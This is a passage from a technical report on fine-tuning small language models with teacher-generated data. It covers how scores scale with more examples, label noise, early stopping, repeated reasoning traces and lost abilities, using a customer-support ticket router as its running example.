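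Their questions came from a graduate-level exam set, with 1,833 in maths and 2,010 in physics. The teacher answered each question repeatedly until it had 32 correct answers, as judged by another model that could see the official answer. The students trained on the first r of these. Guo and colleagues expected the scores to follow this curve:

P(r) = P∞ − A r^(−a)

P(r) is the student's accuracy, P∞ is a ceiling set by the questions and the teacher, and A and a are positive constants. The argument for this shape treats the test score as the sum of many small skills, such as a particular substitution or a way of checking units. It runs as follows:

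1. The student acquires a skill if at least one training answer demonstrates it.
2. Suppose one round of answers, with one answer per question, demonstrates a skill with probability q. Then r rounds all miss it with probability (1 − q)^r. If q is one half, eight rounds almost never miss the skill. If q is 1 percent, eight rounds miss it 92 percent of the time, and 32 rounds still miss it 72 percent of the time.
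3. Common skills are therefore covered after a few rounds, and nearly all the remaining gap comes from rare ones.
4. If the probabilities of the rare skills follow a power law, averaging over them gives a gap that shrinks in proportion to r^(−a).
5. Skills with q = 0 never appear, however many answers the teacher writes. The ceiling P∞ is the score a student would reach with every other skill.

The fourth step is an assumption taken from earlier work on scaling laws. If all skills were about equally common, the gap would shrink exponentially instead. The result has the same form as the rectified law with D_l set to zero, but the floor has a different meaning. Adding more answers to existing questions cannot raise P∞, though adding new questions can.

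The table gives the students' accuracy, averaged over three training runs:

| Subject | Teacher | Student | 16 answers (%) | 32 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen2-7B | 39.8 | 42.4 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 38.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2-7B | 32.9 | 33.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.1 | 34.0 |
| Physics | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen2-7B | 28.5 | 30.2 |
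| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2-7B | 25.6 | 26.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9 | 26.7 |

The Llama student scored 29.3 percent when trained on one DeepSeek answer per maths question. Its score rose by about two points on average each time the number of answers doubled, so the second answer added about as much as the last 16 together.

It is less clear whether these curves are approaching a ceiling. Guo and colleagues fitted their formula to the results for up to 16 answers and used it to predict the score for 32. The predictions were off by 0.45 points on average, compared with 0.54 for a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which has no ceiling. That difference is too small to show whether a ceiling exists. The best evidence for one is that the Llama student with the weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, stopped improving after 16 answers in both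 subjects.

The stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1, produced better students in every pairing, by up to 8.6 points at 32 answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher raises the highest performance a student can reach. Wrong answers can't explain much of the difference, since nearly all the training answers were correct. But the pipeline dropped questions for which the teacher produced too few correct answers, so DeepSeek's students may have trained on more questions as well as better solutions.

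### New questions or more answers

To compare using more questions with using more answers per question, Guo and colleagues trained students on a quarter, half or all of the questions, and adjusted the number of answers per question to keep the total number of answers equal. The smallest total allowed one answer to every question, two to half of them or four to a quarter. In physics, using all the questions was best at every total. In maths, using all the questions made no difference at the smallest total and was better at the largest.

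A repeat of the test used a broader set of science questions, with Qwen3-4B as the student. Training on one answer to each of 320,000 questions produced a better student than training on two answers to each of 160,000 or four to each of 80,000, and the advantage grew with the budget. For the router, this suggests that labelling 2,000 different tickets once would work better than labelling 1,000 tickets twice.

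If the company has no more real tickets, it could ask the teacher to invent variations on the old ones. When Guo and colleagues did this with their exam questions, the student improved, but only because it had more examples. When the total number of examples was the same, extra answers to the real questions worked better than invented variations.

Qin and colleagues had more success with invented questions. They generated up to 300,000 questions from 2,000 web documents. Rephrasing the questions already in the documents soon stopped helping, as did asking the teacher to write in the voice of different people. But when the teacher first extracted the concepts in a document and then wrote questions that combined them in new ways, scores were still rising at 150 questions per document. The two studies may differ because a web document contains much more material for new questions than a single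 exam question does.

Guo and colleagues also tried other ways of getting more out of the same questions and teacher. They lowered the sampling temperature, picked the answers that differed most from one another, gave the teacher different personas, stopped filtering out wrong answers, and had a model correct the wrong ones. None of these reliably beat plain rejection sampling. In maths, the eight variants' average scores ranged from 0.99 points below rejection sampling to 0.35 points above.

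The most relevant result for noisy data comes from the unfiltered variant. In physics, it raised the share of wrong answers from 3 to 43 percent, yet the student's best score rose by 0.3 points. Removing the filter also brought back questions that the teacher usually gets wrong, which may have made up for some of the damage. In a version that kept the original questions, 15 percent of the answers were wrong and the best score fell by 0.5 points. Both changes are tiny compared with the damage from flipped labels in classification. Unlike a wrong label, a long solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps for the student to learn from.

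The temperature results suggest that new content explains only part of the gain from extra answers. At a temperature of 0.001, a teacher's repeated answers to a question should be nearly identical. Yet the Llama student trained on 32 such answers per question from DeepSeek's maths data reached 36.3 percent, compared with 38.6 at the normal temperature and 29.3 with a single answer. Every student trained for eight epochs, so using 32 answers per question also meant about 32 times as many training steps. Much of the gain may have come from those extra steps, in which case more epochs on fewer examples might have produced some of it.

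### Training on answers or on probabilities

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether matching a teacher's probabilities still beats training on responses alone as the dataset grows. The students were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the data was Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,000 instructions and responses. One set of students trained on the responses alone, by SFT. The other went through SFT and then learned to match the token probabilities of a 70B teacher, on both the dataset's responses and text the student had written. The teacher had trained on the same examples as the students.

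These are the average scores over five tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following:

| Examples | 1B, SFT | 1B, matching | 3B, SFT | 3B, matching | 8B, SFT | 8B, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 26.9 | 29.3 | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| 20,000 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| 40,000 | 23.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 | 35.7 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| 80,000 | 24.1 | 24.2 | 36.6 | 36.1 | 48.7 | 48.2 |
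| 100,000 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 48.7 |
| 150,000 | 24.9 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| 200,000 | 25.3 | 25.6 | 39.6 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 50.5 |
| 500,000 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 40.7 | 40.8 | 51.2 | 51.4 |
| 939,000 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 40.7 | 40.8 | 51.6 | 51.5 |

Matching probabilities helped at every size up to 40,000 examples and made little consistent difference after that. The paper's text mentions gains of up to 5 percent, but the largest gain in these averages is 2.4 points. Even that may overstate the benefit of matching, because the students that matched probabilities had trained for longer.

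The SFT columns also show where adding data alone stops helping much. The 8B student gained 8 points between 10,000 and 150,000 examples, but only one more from the remaining 789,000. The 3B student gained almost nothing after 500,000 examples, though the 1B student gained nearly four points in the final increase in data.

Liu and colleagues think the advantage fades because the teacher and student learned from the same examples, so with enough data the student can learn most of what the teacher could teach it directly from the responses. They tested this by comparing a student in training with a frozen copy of itself on the same batches. The student was often no better than the frozen copy when its teacher had learned from the same data, but it pulled steadily ahead when the teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. That model had trained on far more data, including human feedback, and it raised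 the 8B student's average by about 4 points even with all 939,000 examples.

In Guo and colleagues' terms, the new teacher widened the source, because it had learned things that were not in the dataset and the student learned some of them from its probabilities. The original teacher had also learned much that the student hadn't, since it scored 66.4 on the same tests and the student scored 51.6. Either its probabilities on these texts weren't a good way to pass that on, or the student was too small to absorb it.

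### When more data lowers the score

More data sometimes hurts, although under the rectified law it never can. The Tulu 3 study includes one case that is not visible in its average scores. As the dataset grew from 10,000 to 939,000 examples, the 8B SFT student's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 38.4 to 34.7, while its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 49.0 to 69.5.

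Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the clearest warning about synthetic data in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*. They had GPT-4o write questions and answers about longer texts, and short stories whose last sentence the student model had to supply. They controlled the variety of the data by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others, or by giving GPT-4o between 20 and 10,000 story topics. They then measured the student model's loss on test data written entirely by people.

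Zhu and colleagues trained students of 124 million and 1 billion parameters on 5 to 25 generated question-answer pairs per text. The larger datasets gave worse results. As the variety of the data increased, the 124M student got worse at answering questions, while the 1B student improved at first and then got worse.

Other experiments in the study mixed generated and human examples. With the total number of examples fixed, replacing even 10 percent of the human examples with generated ones raised the test loss. The team also tried adding more and more generated examples to a set of about 2,000 human ones. On the question-answering task, this helped at first, but the 1B student got worse once generated examples made up 80 percent of the data. On the story task, the students gradually got worse as the generated share grew.

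A higher loss here doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. The loss measures how well the student predicts the exact words a person wrote, so learning GPT-4o's phrasing raises the loss even when the student's answer is right. GPT-4o's story endings also differed in length from the human ones, which would have raised the loss further.

Gains usually level off when the measure is closer to the task. Kaddour and Liu trained a student model to turn database facts into sentences, starting from about 354 human examples. Adding the same number of synthetic examples raised the score substantially, to 52.8 on a measure of overlap with human-written text, but adding five times as many gave the same score.

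### Repetition, mismatch and systematic noise

Repeated content is probably the main reason gains level off. When a teacher writes 25 questions about one text, the questions soon start to overlap. Zhu and colleagues argue that one pass through such data works like several passes through a smaller set. This helped their 124M student, which had trouble fitting the data, but led the 8B student to overfit. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) found that language models' answers used less varied wording than human ones. They also found that Llama models were worse at predicting human text after fine-tuning on answers from one model than on answers from four. They did not measure whether the students became worse at any particular task, so their results support the repetition explanation but don't prove it.

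A mismatch between the training data and the test better explains some of the declines. On one measure of distance from the human data, the generated stories scored between 2.5 and 3.0, while the generated questions and answers scored about 0.01. Training on more stories therefore fitted the student more closely to a kind of text that the test did not contain. The low score for the questions and answers suggests that mismatch was not the problem on that task, where repetition is the more likely cause. The drop on MMLU-Pro also looks like mismatch, if the Tulu 3 data teaches a student to follow instructions but weakens some of what it learned in pretraining.

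Systematic noise can limit how far the student's error rate falls, and in principle adding more noisy data can even raise it. Suppose the router's student can already classify failed downloads as technical problems from pretraining, but the teacher mislabels failed invoice downloads. A few hundred tickets may include too few of these cases to change the student's predictions, while 10,000 would train it to repeat the teacher's mistake consistently. None of these experiments isolates this effect. It seems to matter less for long solutions, since the unfiltered physics answers did little harm, and probably more for labels, since Lu and Smith saw scores level off earlier with a teacher's labels than with gold ones.

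The company can look for these causes by training on a quarter, half and all of its data, and scoring each student against both the gold labels and the teacher's. If agreement with the teacher keeps rising but accuracy on the gold labels doesn't, the student is learning the teacher's mistakes. If neither is rising, then probably either the new tickets repeat the old ones or the student has reached its own limit.

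### When a few hundred examples are enough

On the task of turning facts into sentences, Kaddour and Liu raised their student's score from 39.7 to 52.9 by adding about 354 teacher-labelled examples to the same number of human ones. Using five times as many synthetic examples raised it to 54.4. Training on all 35,426 human examples gave 55.8, so the first few hundred synthetic examples closed most of the gap to training on the full human dataset.

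Small sets can also work for reasoning. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained student models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on four maths and logic tasks. A thousand synthetic examples gave better results than a thousand from the original datasets, probably because the synthetic answers had clearer formatting and spelled out the reasoning. Results improved further when the team repeatedly found the questions the student was least certain about and had the teacher generate similar ones. Choosing questions at random took 1.3 to 2 times as much data to match the best selection method.

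A few hundred examples are most likely to be enough under these conditions:

- The student can nearly do the task already, and mainly needs to learn the format or the names of the categories. In the rectified law, this means a large D_l.
- The inputs are real and varied, and every important kind appears often enough. If 3 percent of tickets concern account access, a set of 300 contains about nine of them.
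- Most of the labels are right. By the rule for random noise with two classes, matching 300 clean examples takes about 830 when 20 percent of the labels are wrong.

The first condition depends on the student as well as the task. Liu and colleagues trained students on about 1,100 school science questions, using the teacher's probabilities. The 8B student got 77.1 percent right and the 1B student 38.1 percent. Adding 100,000 synthetic questions raised the 8B student to 85.4 percent and the 1B student to 70.2 percent. Even for the 1B student, the gains were largest at the start and shrank well before all 100,000 questions had been added.

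The company can test whether more data would still help by training the router on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tickets, with several runs at each size. If the last two doublings each improve the router by less than the typical difference between runs of the same size, labelling more tickets of the same kind is unlikely to be worth the money. Correcting the existing labels or adding kinds of ticket that the set lacks would probably help more.

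## When a student starts to overfit

People who fine-tune small models use "overfitting" for at least three problems. The student may memorise its training examples, learn the teacher's systematic errors, or lose abilities that the new task doesn't use. Validation loss, which most people check first, can miss the last two.

Memorisation is the textbook kind of overfitting. The router's agreement with the teacher's labels keeps rising on the training tickets but not on the validation tickets.

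A router that has learned the teacher's errors sends new invoice-download tickets to billing, just as the teacher did. These errors don't show up in the validation loss, because the teacher labelled the validation set too. With gold labels, the company can find the tickets that the teacher got wrong and measure how often the router gives the same wrong answer.

A student may learn to sort tickets perfectly but lose the ability to write a sensible reply to one. The company can't detect this from the ticket data, so it has to test the student's other abilities before and after training.

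### Common patterns first, wrong labels later

When some labels are wrong at random, a student usually learns the common patterns first and memorises the wrong labels later. Suppose 100 tickets mention a double charge, and the teacher labelled 80 of them "billing" and scattered the remaining 20 among the other three teams. Early in training, the 80 correct labels all push the student towards "billing", while the 20 wrong ones push it in three different directions, so it predicts "billing" for all 100.

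The correct tickets then have a low loss and cause only small updates. The wrong tickets still have a high loss, so they have more influence on later training. The student can lower the loss on the wrong tickets only by learning what makes each one unusual, such as a customer's name. Early stopping means keeping a version of the student from before this happens.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the training examples fall into tight clusters and that only a limited share of the labels in each cluster are wrong (up to a quarter when there are two classes). After a certain number of training steps, the network gives the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. To fit the wrong labels, its weights must move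 much further from their starting values, which takes many more steps. Because the limit applies within each cluster, the proof doesn't cover a teacher that mislabels a whole cluster, such as every invoice-download ticket.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports experiments in which image classifiers first predict the true class of many mislabelled images and later switch to the wrong labels.

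Pretrained text models have a long pause between the two stages. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to find names in text after shuffling up to half of the labels. They describe three phases:

- Fitting: scores on the training and validation sets both rise quickly.
- Settling: neither score changes much for several epochs, and BERT ignores the wrong labels almost completely.
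- Memorisation: the training score rises again as BERT learns the wrong labels one by one, and the validation score falls.

During the settling phase, 30 percent noise lowered the validation score by only 0.9 percent. RoBERTa and DeBERTa went through the same phases. The settling phase got shorter as the noise increased, and it did not occur in a BERT model without pretraining. Because this phase usually lasts several epochs, the exact stopping point matters less for a pretrained text model than for many other networks.

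The drawback is that BERT can ignore rare classes as if they were noise. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the training sentences that contained place names, BERT needed about 25 such sentences to predict that class at all, and its score levelled off at around 100 sentences. A router with only a couple of dozen account-access tickets in its training set might never predict "account access".

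Text generators seem to learn in the same order. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on reasoning tasks with a small share of wrong answers. Early in training, the models processed the mislabelled examples much like correct ones. Even after they had memorised the wrong answers perfectly, their internal layers still computed the correct answers.

### How much early stopping helps

The BERT experiments by Zhu and colleagues show how much accuracy early stopping can save. They trained BERT until the training loss stopped falling, then compared the final version with the one that did best on the validation set. These are the accuracies on correctly labelled test data:

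| Task | Wrong training labels | Trained to the end (%) | Stopped early (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news | None | 94.1 | 94.4 |
| | 40%, random | 84.5 | 92.4 |
| | 60%, random | 61.6 | 89.5 |
| | 70%, random | 43.8 | 85.5 |
| Film reviews | 20%, random | 86.3 | 92.1 |
| | 40%, random | 65.1 | 85.9 |
| Yorùbá news | 33%, from keyword rules | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| Hausa news | 50%, from keyword rules | 47.0 | 47.0 |

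Early stopping improved results by 6 to 42 percentage points when the label errors were random, but by less than one point when the labels came from keyword rules. BERT apparently learned the rules' mistakes alongside their correct answers, so no early version of the model had learned the task without the mistakes.

The validation labels in these runs were as noisy as the training labels. On the news articles, using clean validation labels would have changed the result by about 0.1 points at 40 percent noise, 0.6 at 60 percent and 2.0 at 70 percent. Random errors don't normally change which version of the student scores best, so the company can use the teacher's own labels to decide when to stop training if the teacher's errors are close to random.

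Some early-stopping methods need no validation set. The method in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) counts how many training examples get a different prediction from one epoch to the next, averages this count over a few epochs, and stops training at the first low point. The count falls while the network learns common patterns and rises again when it starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them disturbs its other predictions. The main experiments used image networks, and the low point may be harder to locate in a text model that hardly changes for several epochs.

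The training method may also affect how soon memorisation begins. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which LoRA was more resistant to label noise than full fine-tuning.

### Networks that break the usual pattern

Fitting wrong labels doesn't always make a network worse. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars' labels, but larger and deeper ones did not, and they reached their best test accuracy after memorising every random label. The result was similar when the researchers replaced the cars with randomly labelled cats and dogs.

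Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solved a simpler case exactly. They studied a kernel method, which makes predictions from the similarity between a new example and the training examples. One part of the kernel, with strength μ₁, learns a rule shared by all the examples, while another part, with strength μ⋆, can fit each example separately. If a share ε of the labels are coin flips, early stopping helps only when

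μ₁/μ⋆ > c(ε), where c(ε) = [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

The threshold c falls from about 0.83 when 20 percent of the labels are coin flips to 0.55 when 40 percent are, so early stopping helps in more cases as the noise grows. Below the threshold, test error keeps falling until the learner has fitted every label. Above it, stopping early lowers test error by only a few tenths of a percentage point in the worked example. The theory shows that training to the end can be best despite noisy labels, but it doesn't explain why large image networks behave that way.

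Training the router to the end based on this result would be risky. BERT lost about 6 points on film reviews when it was trained to the end, even though only 20 percent of the labels were wrong. The image experiment also had milder noise, because assigning 20 percent of the labels at random between two classes makes only about 10 percent of all labels wrong.

Networks can learn wrong labels faster than right ones, reversing the usual order. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. In the first epochs, the networks learned the wrong labels slightly faster. A three-layer network trained on handwritten digits did the same. In both cases, every update used the whole training set, and Liu and Lu suggest that mislabelled examples can then have a stronger influence than correct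 ones. Language models normally train on small batches and start from a pretrained model, so this may not apply to them.

Liu and Lu also found that the networks had learned the correct rule even though they had memorised wrong labels. The weights of each neuron formed a wave-like pattern, and keeping only its strongest frequency removed most of the memorised noise. This brought test accuracy close to 100 percent, even when 80 percent of the training labels had been wrong. The result fits the evidence from *Reason to Rote* that memorising wrong answers can hide a skill without removing it. But the method requires knowing how the network represents the rule for addition, and nobody knows how a network represents the rules for sorting tickets.

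### Copying the teacher's errors within one epoch

A student can start copying systematic errors before it has seen any example twice. The best-known evidence comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones. The models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the largest students were far bigger than the small models in this report. One task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

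When the student was only slightly stronger than its teacher, its accuracy on the true labels usually rose throughout training, but when it was much stronger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student was getting better at predicting the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. It couldn't have been memorising repeated examples, because it hadn't yet seen any example twice.

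Burns and colleagues measured the damage from overfitting as a share of the accuracy gap between the teacher and the same student trained on true labels. On a set of language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of this gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using the teacher's labels to choose when to stop. If the teacher scored 60 percent and the student trained on true labels scored 80, those gains would be 3 and 2 points of accuracy. A company could use a small validation set with true labels to decide when to stop, although Burns and colleagues treated this as cheating because they were studying tasks for which no true labels exist.

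Later theory describes how such a student can first correct its teacher and then lose the benefit. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a simple teacher network and a more flexible student. Examples can contain an easy clue to the right label, a hard clue, or both. The teacher can use only the easy clue, so it guesses when that clue is missing. In the router's case, the easy clue might be an error code and the hard clue the customer's description of a failed download. When a ticket has both, the teacher labels it correctly from the code, and the student can learn from such tickets what the description means. The student can then sort tickets that have no code, even though the teacher got many of those wrong.

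Oh and colleagues proved that, with plenty of data, the student can reach almost zero test error while its predictions still differ from many of the teacher's labels. In their experiments, training until the student matched all of those labels raised its test error back to about the teacher's level. But the teacher's errors in this setup are close to random guesses. A consistent mistake, such as sending every download ticket without a code to billing, would have been easier for the student to learn.

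### Repeating long reasoning traces

Training on long reasoning traces, the step-by-step solutions that precede a final answer, can work very differently from training on labels. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) compared training once on many traces with training many times on a few. They fixed training at 51,200 updates of one example each, so a student could see 51,200 examples once or 1,600 examples 32 times.

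Kopiczko and colleagues used the base versions of Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B as students. The training data was a public collection of traces written by stronger models, covering maths, coding, instructions and general conversation. The researchers removed traces longer than 10,000 tokens and trained each student separately, starting from its base model. They chose each student's learning rate using its single-epoch run, which if anything favoured training for one epoch.

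They tested the students on two years of the AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems a year, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average accuracy over these three tests, counting each AIME year as one. "Memorised" is the share of tokens the student predicts correctly in a sample of training answers, given the tokens before each one.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B: accuracy | Memorised | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Memorised | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Memorised |
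|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 75.7 | 15.0 | 76.6 | 8.4 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 78.8 | 18.9 | 79.4 | 16.2 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 84.1 | 25.4 | 84.2 | 21.8 | 88.5 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 92.2 | 33.4 | 91.6 | 29.1 | 96.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 98.0 | 37.6 | 97.7 | 25.7 | 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 34.4 | 100.0 | 18.7 | 100.0 |
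| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 30.4 | 100.0 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

Olmo3-7B scored 39 percent after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17 percent after one epoch on 51,200. Its validation loss rose substantially with more epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have produced one of the worst students.

Too much repetition hurt the other two models. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1 percent after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4 percent after 128, which was still better than its score after one epoch. Qwen3-8B peaked at 16 epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues conclude that gains level off once a student has fully memorised its training answers, but both Qwen models did best slightly before that point. Qwen3-4B also trained at a learning rate 50 percent higher than the others, which may partly explain why it memorised faster and peaked sooner.

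The experiment compares ways of using a fixed number of updates, so it doesn't show that 1,600 examples are better than 51,200 when the student can train for 32 epochs on either set. Extra examples did help in a related run with traces from a stronger teacher, Qwen3-8B. After 16 epochs, Olmo3-7B scored 26.1 percent when trained on 400 of the teacher's traces and 35.5 percent when trained on 1,600.

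The validation loss can rise while the scores improve because it measures how well the student predicts exact wording, as it did in the experiments with GPT-4o's stories and questions. As training continues, the student becomes more confident in its own way of solving problems, which raises the loss wherever the held-out trace uses a different method.

### Answers that never end

Much of the improvement came from students learning to finish their answers. Kopiczko and colleagues cut off each answer at 30,000 tokens, and an answer without a conclusion normally counted as wrong. Olmo3-7B finished 24 percent of its answers within that limit after one epoch and about 89 percent after 32 epochs.

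An appendix gives more detail for GPQA, with overall scores a few points higher than in the main results:

| Epochs | Examples | Answers that finished (%) | All answers correct (%) | Finished answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

The overall score tripled, but accuracy among the finished answers hardly changed. The simplest reading is that the student learned from repetition to finish its answers rather than to reason better. But its reasoning may have improved too. After one epoch, the student may have finished mainly the easier questions. In that case, similar accuracy when it finished nearly all the questions would be an improvement. The appendix doesn't break down the scores this way for the AIME, where Olmo3-7B's scores also rose sharply.

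It isn't obvious why repetition would teach a student to stop. Each trace has one ending, so a student that sees 51,200 traces once and a student that sees 1,600 traces 32 times both practise 51,200 endings. Kopiczko and colleagues describe the advantage of repetition as an open problem. Fine-tuning may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has, and this may work better once the student has learned a consistent way to answer.

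### Repetition with a weak teacher

Kopiczko and colleagues also varied the teacher. They had Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B each write solutions to the same maths problems, then trained Olmo3-7B on each set separately. These are the best results at two training budgets, averaged over the same three tests. The pass rate is the share of problems that the student solved at least once in several attempts.

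| Teacher | Updates | Best accuracy (%) | Best pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6,400 | 21.6 | 54.0 |
| | 25,600 | 20.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6,400 | 26.1 | 55.0 |
| | 25,600 | 35.5 | 66.6 |

Repeating examples helped with both teachers. With the weak one, the best accuracy was 2.2 percent after one epoch on 6,400 examples and 21.6 percent after 32 epochs on 200. Quadrupling the training budget helped only with the stronger teacher; with the weak one, the best pass rate fell by 4.5 points.

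Kopiczko and colleagues compare this fall to the damage that Burns and colleagues saw from long training on a weak teacher's labels. The evidence for a decline is thin. One AIME problem changes the average pass rate by 1.1 points, so the fall could come from about four problems, and there seems to have been only one run per setting. With 16 epochs at each budget, the larger budget gave a slightly higher pass rate, 49.2 percent against 46.5. It is safer to conclude that more solutions from the weak teacher stopped helping. The teacher's mistakes may not be the reason, since traces with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones in another of the team's experiments.

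### Losing other abilities

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pretraining. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory. Accuracy was highest after training on 240 examples, and larger training sets often lowered it.

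The questions and answers came from facts in Wikipedia, not from a teacher model, so noisy labels are unlikely to explain the decline. The models also trained for only one epoch, which rules out repetition as the cause. The decline depended on how often the pretrained model could already complete the facts correctly. Ye and colleagues sorted the facts by this rate and trained on each group separately.

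When Llama-3-8B trained on facts it had never completed correctly, its accuracy was 8.9 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. The paper's headline figure, a decline of up to 14 percent, appears to compare 1,920 of these unknown facts with 240 facts that the model partly knew. If so, the paper's other figures imply that going from 240 to 1,920 partly known facts lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The paper's warning therefore applies mainly to training a model on facts it doesn't know, and less to using more than 240 examples.

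Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. Llama-3-8B correctly answered 83.5 percent of the test questions about its best-known facts after training on 1,920 unknown facts, compared with 93.2 percent after training on the same number of well-known facts. Some of the lost knowledge was probably still in the model, because Ye and colleagues improved accuracy by returning many of the most heavily changed parameters to their original values. A teacher's answers may well contain facts that a small student doesn't know, so the same could happen with synthetic data, but Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

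A more dramatic example comes from *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (Mai, 2025). Mai fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 2,000 examples with a memory-saving form of LoRA. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 33.5 to 3.7 percent. Accuracy on a common-sense test stayed at about 61 percent, while accuracy on a 100-question computer science test fell from 47 to 34 percent, with wide margins of error.

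The training data was Alpaca, a broad collection of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, so training on one narrow task does not explain this result. The starting score of 33.5 percent is also questionable, because it is very high for a base model of this size and looks more like the score of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B. If Mai measured that version at the start but fine-tuned the base model, little or no arithmetic ability may have been lost. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

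The Tulu 3 experiments are better evidence that broad instruction data can weaken an ability, because the 8B student's score on MMLU-Pro fell by nearly 4 points as the data grew. Repetition doesn't necessarily make such losses worse. Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B's score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, dropped less after many epochs on 200 examples than after one epoch on a larger set with the same number of updates.

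None of this matters much for a router that only sorts tickets, but it does if the company also wants the model to draft replies or answer questions about its products. LoRA makes the loss easier to undo, because the original weights stay frozen and the company can switch off the added matrices for other jobs.

### Which curve to watch

When the model outputs a short label, the most useful curve is accuracy on gold-labelled validation examples. The company could have staff check the labels on 500 of its 1,000 validation tickets, then score the router on those tickets several times during the first epoch and after each later epoch. With 500 tickets, a drop of one or two points may be chance.

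A second curve, showing how often the router agrees with the teacher on the validation tickets, helps to explain a drop in accuracy. If agreement falls too, the router is probably memorising individual tickets, and the company should keep an earlier version. If agreement is still rising, the router is copying the teacher's mistakes. An earlier version may be slightly better, but correcting the labels is likely to help more. If accuracy and agreement both hold steady and only the validation loss gets worse, the router has probably become overconfident, which is a problem only if the company uses its probabilities.

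When a student trains on long reasoning traces, validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend tracking the percentage of tokens in the training answers that the student predicts correctly. Their three students were at or near their best when this percentage reached 96 to 98, which took 8 epochs for Qwen3-4B and 16 for the other two. These numbers come from one training recipe, so it makes sense to save several checkpoints around that point and compare their final answers on held-out problems.

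The company should also record how many of the student's answers finish before the length limit. If many don't, more epochs will probably help. If nearly all finish but the student still gets the problems wrong, it more likely needs better or more varied traces.

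## What filtering, human data and noise-tolerant training repair

Early stopping leaves the teacher's errors in the data. A company can look for the errors before training, add human-labelled examples, or change the training so that suspect labels have less influence. The results depend heavily on whether the student is learning short labels or long solutions.

### Asking people about doubtful labels

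Some teachers report a probability for each label, which gives a rough idea of which labels to doubt. Entropy measures how evenly the teacher spreads its probability:

H(Y | X = x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

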